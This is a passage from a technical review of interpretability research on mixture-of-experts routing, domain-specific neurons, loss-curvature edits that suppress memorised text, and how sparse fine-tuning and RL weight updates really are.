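In later models, context also affects which experts are chosen. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming one. The two uses activated mostly the same experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, but the experts diverged in later layers. The researchers suspect that OpenMoE behaved differently because it had not trained for long enough. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) also found that token identity is the main influence on expert choice near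 the input. In a middle layer, the experts chosen for different tokens overlapped 14 times as much as random choices would, which suggests that the shared context influenced the choice.

The router's design helps to explain both results. Because it only multiplies h by a matrix, the scores of two tokens can't differ by more than a fixed multiple of the difference between their vectors:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

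Early in the network, the hidden state h mostly reflects the token itself. Attention then adds information about the context, which changes the choice of experts. A text's domain affects routing by affecting h, as do its wording, language and format. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to competition problems, written by language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different problems by the same language model.

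Format may also explain why Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found little specialisation by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, they compared nine subject areas of MMLU in three models and found that the top experts for different areas overlapped by about 87%. They call the experts that appeared most consistently a "standing committee". But they recorded routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end alike whatever the subject. Chen and Yao instead averaged routing over 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code. In their model, the 64 most-used experts for the two kinds of text overlapped by only 16%, less than the 25% expected by chance.

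Wang, Xu and colleagues also disabled the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12% and raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to more than a third. They did not disable random experts for comparison, so the committee's members may not be unusually important. The missing answers also suggest that the model was generally impaired, rather than that it lost something all subjects share.

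Few experts seem devoted to a single domain, even where experts differ between domains. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) broke the residual stream into recognisable features and found the 20 that best predicted when the router would pick each expert. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into 11 clusters on average in both models tested, compared with one for a pure domain expert and about 17 for random features. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert because they rarely occur together, the same argument used to explain superposition in neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as performing narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The same expert could also do several unrelated jobs.

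Changing an expert's routing weight tests its influence more directly. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tripled the weight of one expert chosen for mathematics in each of ten models, and accuracy on mathematics questions improved by 3 to 45%. *What Gets Activated* (2026) found that raising the weights of experts linked to mathematics helped in three models and that lowering them generally hurt. These experts evidently influence mathematics, but the ten-model test covered no other subject, so it can't show that they matter less elsewhere.

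### Domain neurons inside experts

If one expert does several jobs, its neurons may divide the work between them. In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models. They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

I = √(Σ_t [p(t) a(t)]²) · ‖w‖

For each token t, a(t) is the neuron's activation and p(t) is its expert's routing weight, which is zero if the router did not pick the expert. ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. For a token where the activation is 2 and the routing weight is 0.5, a neuron with an output vector of length 3 adds a vector of length 3. If it did so for four tokens and added nothing for the rest, its score would be 6.

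Zhou and colleagues used nine groups of texts: free text and multiple-choice questions for each of conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, plus code. They split each group's 128 documents in half and listed the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half. The two lists for the same group overlapped by 58 to 74%, depending on the model, while lists for different groups overlapped by 15 to 24%. Random lists would overlap by about 6%. Between 28 and 40% of the neurons on a group's list appeared on no other group's list.

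Format also affected which neurons ranked highest, separately from subject. On average across several list lengths, free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61 to 67% for two samples with the same subject and format. A list of top neurons for mathematics therefore partly reflects how the mathematics was presented.

The top neurons were also concentrated in a minority of experts, with a tenth of the experts holding 42 to 74% of a group's list. This could produce some of the overlap, because two lists drawn from the same few experts will often contain the same neurons by chance. Zhou and colleagues estimated this effect by fixing the number of neurons that each expert contributed and assuming that those neurons were chosen at random. For example, if an expert with 1,000 neurons contributes 200 to each list, about 40 will match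 by chance. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this calculation gives an overlap of 38% within a group, but the actual overlap was 66%. The lists from the two halves therefore share more neurons within experts than their concentration in the same experts can explain.

That control does not rule out neurons that are prominent in every domain. If each expert's neurons ranked in the same order in every domain, lists for different domains could overlap by up to 29% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they overlapped by only 16%. Some of this gap is sampling noise, since even lists from two samples of the same domain differ in a third of their neurons.

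Zhou and colleagues also addressed the token explanation by recalculating the scores using only tokens that occurred in every group. There were 6 to 11 such tokens, depending on the model.

| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% | 30% |
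| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 73% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 75% | 33% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

Different domains use more similar neurons when the tokens are the same, so token identity explains part of the difference between domains. Most of the difference remains, which means the same token uses different neurons in different contexts. The test covers only a handful of very common tokens, but it is good evidence that token identity alone does not explain the difference.

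These neurons help to explain why experts can be mixed and still favour a domain. Zhou and colleagues called an expert enriched for a domain if it held significantly more of that domain's exclusive neurons than the domain's share of all exclusive neurons would predict. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a domain received 40% of the routing choices on new text from that domain and 14% on text from the others. Part of this difference comes from the way neurons are scored, because a neuron scores higher if its expert receives more tokens. Dividing out the number of tokens roughly halved the difference, from 26 percentage points to 12.5.

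### Removing the domain neurons

To test whether a task needs the neurons that add large vectors, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% of neurons for each group to zero. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced GSM8K scores to about 1% or less, even in models that had scored above 90%. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

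These neurons are clearly necessary, but the experiment does not show that they are specific to their domains. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain, so the code neurons might be just as necessary for mathematics. The score is higher for neurons with large outputs, so the lists could include neurons that produce massive activations, and removing those would harm performance on every task. Programming and mathematics tests also require long answers, which are easily spoiled by any damage to the model.

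One comparison avoids the problem of fragility by using the same test twice. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 84% on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Removing its top neurons for Chinese free text lowered the score to 77%, while removing the same number of top neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%. The effect therefore depended on which neurons were removed, and at least partly on the format of the text used to choose them. In three of the other models, both removals brought the score close to what guessing would produce.

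### Neuron rankings during training

Zhou and colleagues also followed the scores through training. In OLMoE, the median correlation between neuron rankings at successive pretraining checkpoints was 0.94, compared with 0.99 for rankings of whole experts. The small changes accumulated, and the average correlation between neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints was 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

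The separation between domains hardly changed after the first 20 billion of OLMoE's roughly 5 trillion pretraining tokens. At that point, lists from the same group overlapped by 71% and lists from different groups by 21%, close to the final 74% and 24%. Many of the neurons serving each domain must still have changed over the rest of pretraining.

OpenMoE's routing also looks less stable than its developers reported. The ranking of its experts by number of tokens received at 200 billion training tokens had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ranking at 1.1 trillion. The two findings may be compatible, because load balancing keeps the counts close together, so small shifts can reorder the experts even when most tokens still go to the same ones.

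The ranking of neurons by output size barely changed in post-training. Median correlations were 0.997 or higher in OLMoE and Instella, another open model family, except in the step from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, where the correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. The larger changes in pretraining may be partly due to the amount of training between checkpoints, which averaged about 150 billion tokens in OLMoE. The weights may still have changed in post-training, because the ranking reflects only the relative size of the neurons' outputs.

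### Pruning experts for one domain

If domains rely on different experts, a developer who needs only one domain should be able to delete many of the other experts. Chen and Yao ranked the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by their use on code and on Wikipedia text. In each layer, they compared the top half of each ranking, which is 128 experts. The experts used most on code handled 81% of the routing on code, while those used most on Wikipedia text handled only 38%, less than the 50% expected from a random half. Pruning the model for Wikipedia text would therefore remove most of the experts it normally uses for code.

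Keeping the experts on both lists saves little, because together the lists cover 198 of the 256 experts. Two random halves would cover 192 on average. Also keeping the experts for Chinese or medicine would presumably leave even fewer to delete. Ordinary training does not reward gathering a domain's weights into removable experts, although developers can train a model to do this.

These figures measure use, not accuracy. A pruned model's router would send the affected tokens to the remaining experts, which might handle them well or badly. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, found that choosing which experts to keep by their effect on general text caused severe losses in mathematics and programming. Their alternative groups experts by how well they perform on different kinds of text and keeps one from each group. Models pruned this way scored 8.9% higher on average on specialised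 tasks. The method also uses more varied calibration text, which may account for some of the improvement.

Zhou and colleagues instead pruned neurons across all experts, using scores summed over eleven groups of text. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter preserved 91 to 98% of performance on average. Removing half the neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its MBPP programming score from 88% to 4%. When they chose which half to remove using only the five groups of free text, the model scored 67% on MBPP but kept 80% of its multiple-choice performance, rather than just over 90%. Each choice of text better preserved a different kind of task, so the two kinds must depend on partly different neurons. This crossover, like the one between calibration languages in ordinary pruning, is stronger evidence of specialisation than any count of which experts a domain uses.

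## Separating shared and narrow directions by loss curvature

An expert can contain neurons that serve several domains, and superposition suggests that a single neuron can also serve several. A function may therefore be easier to isolate as a direction in weight space, which is a pattern of change across many weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that most text relies on and removed the others from a few layers of a language model. The model lost most of its ability to recite memorised passages. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but kept most of its logical reasoning ability.

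### Curvature along a direction

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along a direction. If the weights start at a minimum of the loss and move a distance t along a direction d, the loss rises by roughly

L(θ + td) − L(θ) ≈ ½t² dᵀHd

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives for every pair of weights, and dᵀHd is the curvature along d. Pruning scores based on ½hθ² use only each weight's own curvature, which can be misleading. Suppose the loss depends on two weights only through their sum, as L = 2(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². Each weight has a curvature of 4, so both look equally important. But the curvature is 8 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and zero in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

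The full Hessian of a large model is too big to compute. Even the block for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would have about 281 trillion entries.

### The K-FAC approximation

Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher information, itself a stand-in for the Hessian. For each token, a weight matrix W receives an input vector a. Training code can also compute a gradient g, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the matrix's outputs. Take a direction uvᵀ, which reads the input along v and writes to the output along u. Moving W a small distance t along it changes the loss on that token by about t(u·g)(v·a). The Fisher curvature is the average square of this effect, leaving out t:

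curvature = E[(u·g)² (v·a)²]

K-FAC assumes that the two factors vary independently, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages:

E[(u·g)²] · E[(v·a)²] = (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv)

Here A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ] are the covariance matrices of the inputs and gradients, respectively. In matrix notation, the approximation is F ≈ G ⊗ A, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A and G have 16.8 million entries each, so they are easy to store. Both are computed without subtracting the mean, so a large input that never varies, such as a massive activation, counts as heavily used.

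The eigenvectors of A are input directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue μ is the mean squared input along one of them. G has output directions u₁, u₂, … with eigenvalues λ in the same way. Pairing output direction i with input direction j gives a direction in weight space with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues rewrote the weight matrix in terms of these pairs:

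C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

The columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors, and the entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of direction uᵢvⱼᵀ that W contains. The method keeps the eigenvector pairs with the largest eigenvalue products λμ until those products add up to a chosen share of the total. It then sets the other entries of C to zero and converts the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

For example, if the λ's are 3 and 1 and the μ's are 2 and 1, the four products are 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. To keep at least 60% of the total, the edit keeps the pairs with products 6 and 3 and drops the other two. The new matrix generally differs from the old one in every entry.

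The ranking does not depend on Cᵢⱼ. By the rule in *Optimal Brain Damage*, removing a direction raises the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so removing a flat direction with a large coefficient can raise the loss more than removing a steep one with a small coefficient. The method is meant to sort directions by how sensitive the loss on typical text is to them, not to find those whose removal raises the loss least.

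### Why memorised text looks flat

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a slight change in the weights can spoil an exact recitation, but Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions. The two approaches are compatible because the earlier studies measured curvature on one example at a time, while K-FAC averages it over many.

Suppose that a shared direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 100 training examples, so its average curvature is 1. A second direction helps the model recite one memorised passage, and has a curvature of 20 on that passage and zero on the other 99 examples. Its average curvature is only 0.2, so it looks five times flatter than the shared direction, even though the loss on the memorised passage is very sensitive to changes along it.

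This works only if different passages rely on different directions. If ten of the 100 examples used the second direction, its average would be 2, and it would look more widely shared than the first. Low average curvature also can't show whether a direction is used for a memorised passage or for a general skill that the sampled text rarely requires.

### Suppressing recitation in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues tested the method mainly on OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. They found 1,000 passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. They used half of these to choose the settings and half for testing, and also tested the model on 512 historical quotations it could finish from memory. They estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text. The final edit changed only the gate- and up-projections in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of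 the total estimated curvature in each matrix.

The researchers compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a list of memorised passages but stays low on other text. They also tried deleting the smallest components of a singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no curvature data.

| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
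|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the harder test because neither BalancedSubnet's training nor the tuning of the curvature edit used them. The curvature edit suppressed far more of them than BalancedSubnet did, which suggests that the directions used by many memorised texts fall in a similar part of the curvature ranking, even if each text uses different ones. However, the edit raised perplexity by 20%, so the removed directions also helped the model predict ordinary text.

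The SVD edit did about as well in this model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest pieces of a matrix may happen to line up with its directions of high curvature. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, which still recited 27.7% of quotations exactly after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. The recitation results alone are therefore only moderate evidence that curvature is the right way to sort the directions.

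To choose which layers to edit, Merullo and colleagues still needed some passages they knew the model had memorised. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company where they did the research, says that the edit can be heavy-handed and can miss some memorised text. The researchers also expect that further training could restore some of the memorisation.

### Arithmetic, facts and logic

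The same edit affected other abilities very unevenly. The last four tests in the table come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with evidence in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
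| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Adjective order | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| Plausible statements about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Merullo and colleagues describe a spectrum in how much the edit affected different tasks. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions with evidence in the prompt, 74 to 86% on facts from memory, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. It retained only 3 to 16% of its recitation.

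The logic scores overstate how well the model's logical ability survived the edit, because the unedited model was already close to guessing on some of these tests. It scored 54% on spotting formal fallacies, where guessing would score 50%, and 35% on tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing would score about 33%, so neither score had much room to fall. Boolean expressions and a puzzle about who is telling the truth are better evidence. The score on the puzzle went from 82.4% to 82.8% after the edit.

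To connect these losses with the removed directions, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each task's inputs to the edited layers pointed along the steepest tenth of directions and the flattest half. Memorised passages activated the flattest half about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions did, and the edit hardly affected OpenBookQA performance. Two-digit sums and TriviaQA questions were closer to memorised text on this measure, and the edit reduced performance on both. The match between activation and performance loss is encouraging, but the detailed comparison covers only four tasks. Inputs can also point strongly along a direction that has little effect on the answer.

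### Narrow directions or fragile tasks

Arithmetic and rare facts might fail because they are fragile, regardless of which directions an edit removes. Wang and Bagci (2026) give good evidence for this possibility in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to all the weights or disabling random neurons, and the other three were pruning with Wanda, pruning with SparseGPT, and a form of quantization. Tasks with short answers failed in nearly the same order each time. Within a model, the typical correlation between these orders was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage and 0.875 for random damage and compression.

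Tasks failed earlier if the intact model gave the correct answer only slightly more probability than the most likely wrong one, if the answer was rare in training text, or if the model had to write it in an exact form. Merullo and colleagues report a very similar effect of rarity. After the curvature edit, accuracy on a common relation such as a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. Random noise also removes rare facts first, so this pattern is weak evidence that low-curvature directions specialise in them.

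Answer format also affects how fragile a task appears. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of fragile tasks, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks with the same answer format. But format can't easily explain the main contrasts in OLMo-2. TriviaQA requires much the same kind of answer with and without evidence, yet the model lost 13 points without evidence and 4 with it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics and stayed at about 26% in computer science.

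BalancedSubnet provides a partial control, since it raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did. It barely affected multi-step arithmetic but cost the model 18 points on both adjective order and statements about sport. The curvature edit showed the opposite pattern. General fragility can't explain this double dissociation, and chance is unlikely to, since each test has about 250 questions. With BalancedSubnet, however, the model often repeats the word "measure" when it detects text that resembles a memorised passage, which may have spoiled some of its answers.

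A more direct control would remove random directions from the same six matrices until perplexity reached 22.8. If arithmetic and recall then fell just as far, low curvature would explain little of the drop. The SVD edit could also serve as a control, but Merullo and colleagues report the full set of task scores only for the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet.

### Networks trained on random labels

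It is hard to know exactly what a language model has memorised, so Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. No general rule predicts a random label, so the network can learn it only by memorising that image. They then removed low-curvature directions from the first and last feed-forward blocks.

The network gave the memorised wrong label 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently kept its general ability to recognise these images, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. An SVD edit suppressed the wrong labels equally well but recovered the true label for 58.9% of the images. These results support the curvature ranking more strongly than the recitation results in OLMo-2 7B do.

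Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea without K-FAC, using networks small enough to compute the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard set of photographs. Keeping only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, but the network then gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had learned for them. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image fell together, however many directions they removed.

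They also trained small transformers to infer a mathematical rule from examples in the prompt. With enough training, these models memorised the rules in their training data and got worse at new ones. Removing low-curvature directions from a feed-forward block reversed about half of that decline, but the same edit to the attention block before it only hurt performance.

Mislabelled photographs gave weaker results than noise images. In the first layer, they contributed to steep and flat directions in the same proportions as correctly labelled ones, perhaps because a mislabelled photograph of a dog still shares most of its features with other dogs. Bernstein and colleagues also showed, in a simplified linear model, that a weak but useful feature can merge with the memorised noise. An edit that removes flat directions then discards both, which may be why OLMo-2's perplexity rose.

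### What the average depends on

The curvature of a direction, and therefore whether it counts as shared, depends on the text that researchers average over. If half the sampled text were arithmetic, the directions used for sums would rank much higher, and an edit might spare them. Bernstein and colleagues saw this kind of dependence with mislabelled photographs. The separation was clear across the whole network when they computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labelled images alone, but broke down when they included the mislabelled ones.

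K-FAC's independence assumption is likely to cause the most error for narrow directions. Suppose (u·g)² and (v·a)² both equal 100 on the same 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Each averages 1, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 1. But their product is 10,000 on that 1% of tokens, so the true average is 100. A mechanism that is active only on sums could have this pattern, and K-FAC would rank it far too low.

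EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC described in *Under the Influence* (2026), keeps the same directions but estimates the curvature along each one separately. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that in small networks K-FAC's errors grew with depth and EK-FAC stayed closer to the true values. Both methods treat each matrix on its own, but *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) reports interactions between layers in language models with up to 7 billion weights. The effect of removing directions from three layers together may therefore differ from the sum of the separate effects.

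The K-FAC approximation is good enough for some purposes. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) found that it protected a small image classifier's old abilities almost as well as exact curvature did. They then used it to insert new facts into language models by changing only low-curvature directions, and general benchmark scores fell by less than 1% on average.

This is compatible with the damage to arithmetic and recall in OLMo-2, because adjusting the weights slightly along a direction raises the loss far less than erasing their whole component along it. If λμ is 0.01, moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.00005, while deleting a component of size 10 raises it by about 0.5. Over that larger distance, the curvature at the starting point may no longer predict the loss well.

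### Lost computation or lost precision

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, correctly reaching 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that such errors may occur because the model has memorised many sums, or because it calculates them with narrowly used directions that need to be exact.

Later work makes pure memorisation less likely. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles. This module could work for sums the model has never seen. It could still have low average curvature because most text contains no sums.

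The edit could have removed part of such a mechanism or made it less precise. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that intact models' errors in long additions cluster where the sum of the lower digits is close to the threshold for carrying a one. The model seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, so a little noise matters most near that threshold. Wang and Bagci found that arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number to add, in all 20 combinations of model and damage they tested. Either an accumulation of small errors or a broken step that the model has to repeat would have this effect.

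The mistake in the sheep problem does not look like a carrying error, because the tens digit is off by four and a carrying error would usually change a digit by one. One example can't show whether the edit reduced the model's precision or removed part of the calculation, but a large set of the edited model's wrong sums could. If the wrong sums clustered near the carry thresholds, lost precision would be the better explanation. If the model also failed on sums far from any threshold, the edit probably removed part of the calculation.

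## Which weights change during fine-tuning

Most of the evidence so far comes from damaging a finished model. Researchers can also compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to see which ones changed. If learning mathematics changed only a small, stable set of weights, the new ability might be stored in them. Two lines of research seemed to support this idea. In one, copying a tiny set of fine-tuned weights into the original model transferred most of a skill. In the other, reinforcement learning (RL) appeared to leave most weights unchanged, though much of this result depends on how computers round weights when storing them.

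### Skill grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of changed weights that could transfer a skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and then copied some of the fine-tuned values into the original model:

θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

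Here θ_pre and θ_ft are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and γ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight. The mask initially selected the weights that had changed most, and was then adjusted for 100 steps to lower the grafted model's loss on the task.

With enough training examples, copying fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On single-sentence tasks, accuracy averaged 91.3%, compared with 92% for the fully fine-tuned model. Copying the weights that had changed most, without adjusting the mask, worked much less well when so few weights were copied, so the size of a weight's change is only a rough guide to whether that change matters.

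In a model trained on several tasks together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped more. Copying the weights for some tasks transferred the ability to do those tasks and related ones, but not the rest.

These few weights account for the improvement from fine-tuning, but the skill also depends on the rest of the network. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their original values, even keeping 90% of the weights failed. For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, 5 and 0.1, and training raises the second to 1. Copying the new second weight into the original model transfers the whole improvement, but the output depends just as much on the first weight.

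Whether a skill fits in a few weights also depends partly on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues mainly used plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few weights can account for most of the change. With AdamW, the usual choice for large language models, they found no small set of weights that worked. AdamW scales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, so most weights move by similar amounts. Adding a penalty on the total movement of the weights made small sets work again. He, Hu and colleagues later used such small sets in *Localize-and-Stitch* to merge fine-tuned models, copying about 1% of the weights from each.

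### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL seemed to concentrate its changes in a minority of weights even without such a penalty. They compared published models before and after training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. The share of weights left unchanged (update sparsity) was 68.5 to 96% after RL and 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Almost every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes were not confined to a few layers.

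How many weights change seems to depend more on the training text than on the choice between SFT and RL. SFT on correct answers that the model had written left 91% of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they count as RL and which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It left only 7 to 8% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. The researchers suggest that a model's weights need to change less when it learns from text to which it already assigns high probability.

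Different runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one were also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights changed in one run were also changed in the other, and 33% in the reverse direction, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance.

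Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with every weight outside the changed set frozen. The new models matched the originals on 94% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, an RL method that rewards individual steps of reasoning. They also scored slightly higher on average.

Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights kept their original values and had ended close to those values in the first run too. In the released models, 81% of the weights were unchanged after DPO and 77% after PRIME. If the proportions were similar in the repeated runs, only about two thirds of the trainable weights matched for DPO and three fifths for PRIME. The experiment also didn't include a control that trained a random set of weights of the same size, so it can't show that the model needed this particular set.

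The updates were sparse but nearly full rank, at 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it contains. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose only non-zero entries fill its diagonal is 99.98% zeros and still has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast this with LoRA, which restricts an update to a few directions.

Rank counts every direction in a weight update, however weak. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), an SFT update to a Qwen model had 97% of full rank, and pure noise had 99.6%. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. The Qwen update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, so much more of its strength was in its leading directions. A nearly full-rank update may therefore get most of its effect from a few directions. *The Path Not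 Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that even rank-1 LoRA can match full RL training, which suggests that the extra directions are often unnecessary.

### Rounding in bfloat16

Zhu and colleagues also challenged the sparsity itself. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between each power of two and the next. For a weight between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, neighbouring values are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart, so the spacing is wider for large weights than for small ones. If a change is smaller than half the spacing, the weight rounds back to its old value. The table shows what happens when training adds 4 × 10⁻⁶ to a stored weight.

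| Stored weight | Distance to the next value up | Half that distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | Unchanged |
| About 0.001 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Moves up by 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would also have missed the second change, which was 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. In their appendix, the model with 96% of its weights unchanged at that tolerance has only 72% unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. Zhu and colleagues counted any difference in the stored value as a change. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the 10⁻⁵ tolerance to two of the same models, and the comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters.

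| Model after RL | Unchanged, tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Across the models Zhu and colleagues examined, RL left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged. The difference is still large, but RL does not always leave more weights unchanged than SFT. Even with the older tolerance, Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with 47%.

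The unchanged weights still receive gradients. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step of RL, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the step. With Adam, a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, which was 3 × 10⁻⁶ in these runs. A single step of that size usually changes a weight's bfloat16 value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008. In the five models they examined, 95 to 98% of weights were larger than that.

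The share of weights that change depends heavily on the number format, even within one run. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average step of RL training on Qwen3-30B-A3B changed 99.5% of the weights in 32-bit precision, but only 2.4% in the 16-bit format FP16, 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The changes were spread across this mixture-of-experts model, and 98% of the expert matrices changed at every one of ten successive steps.

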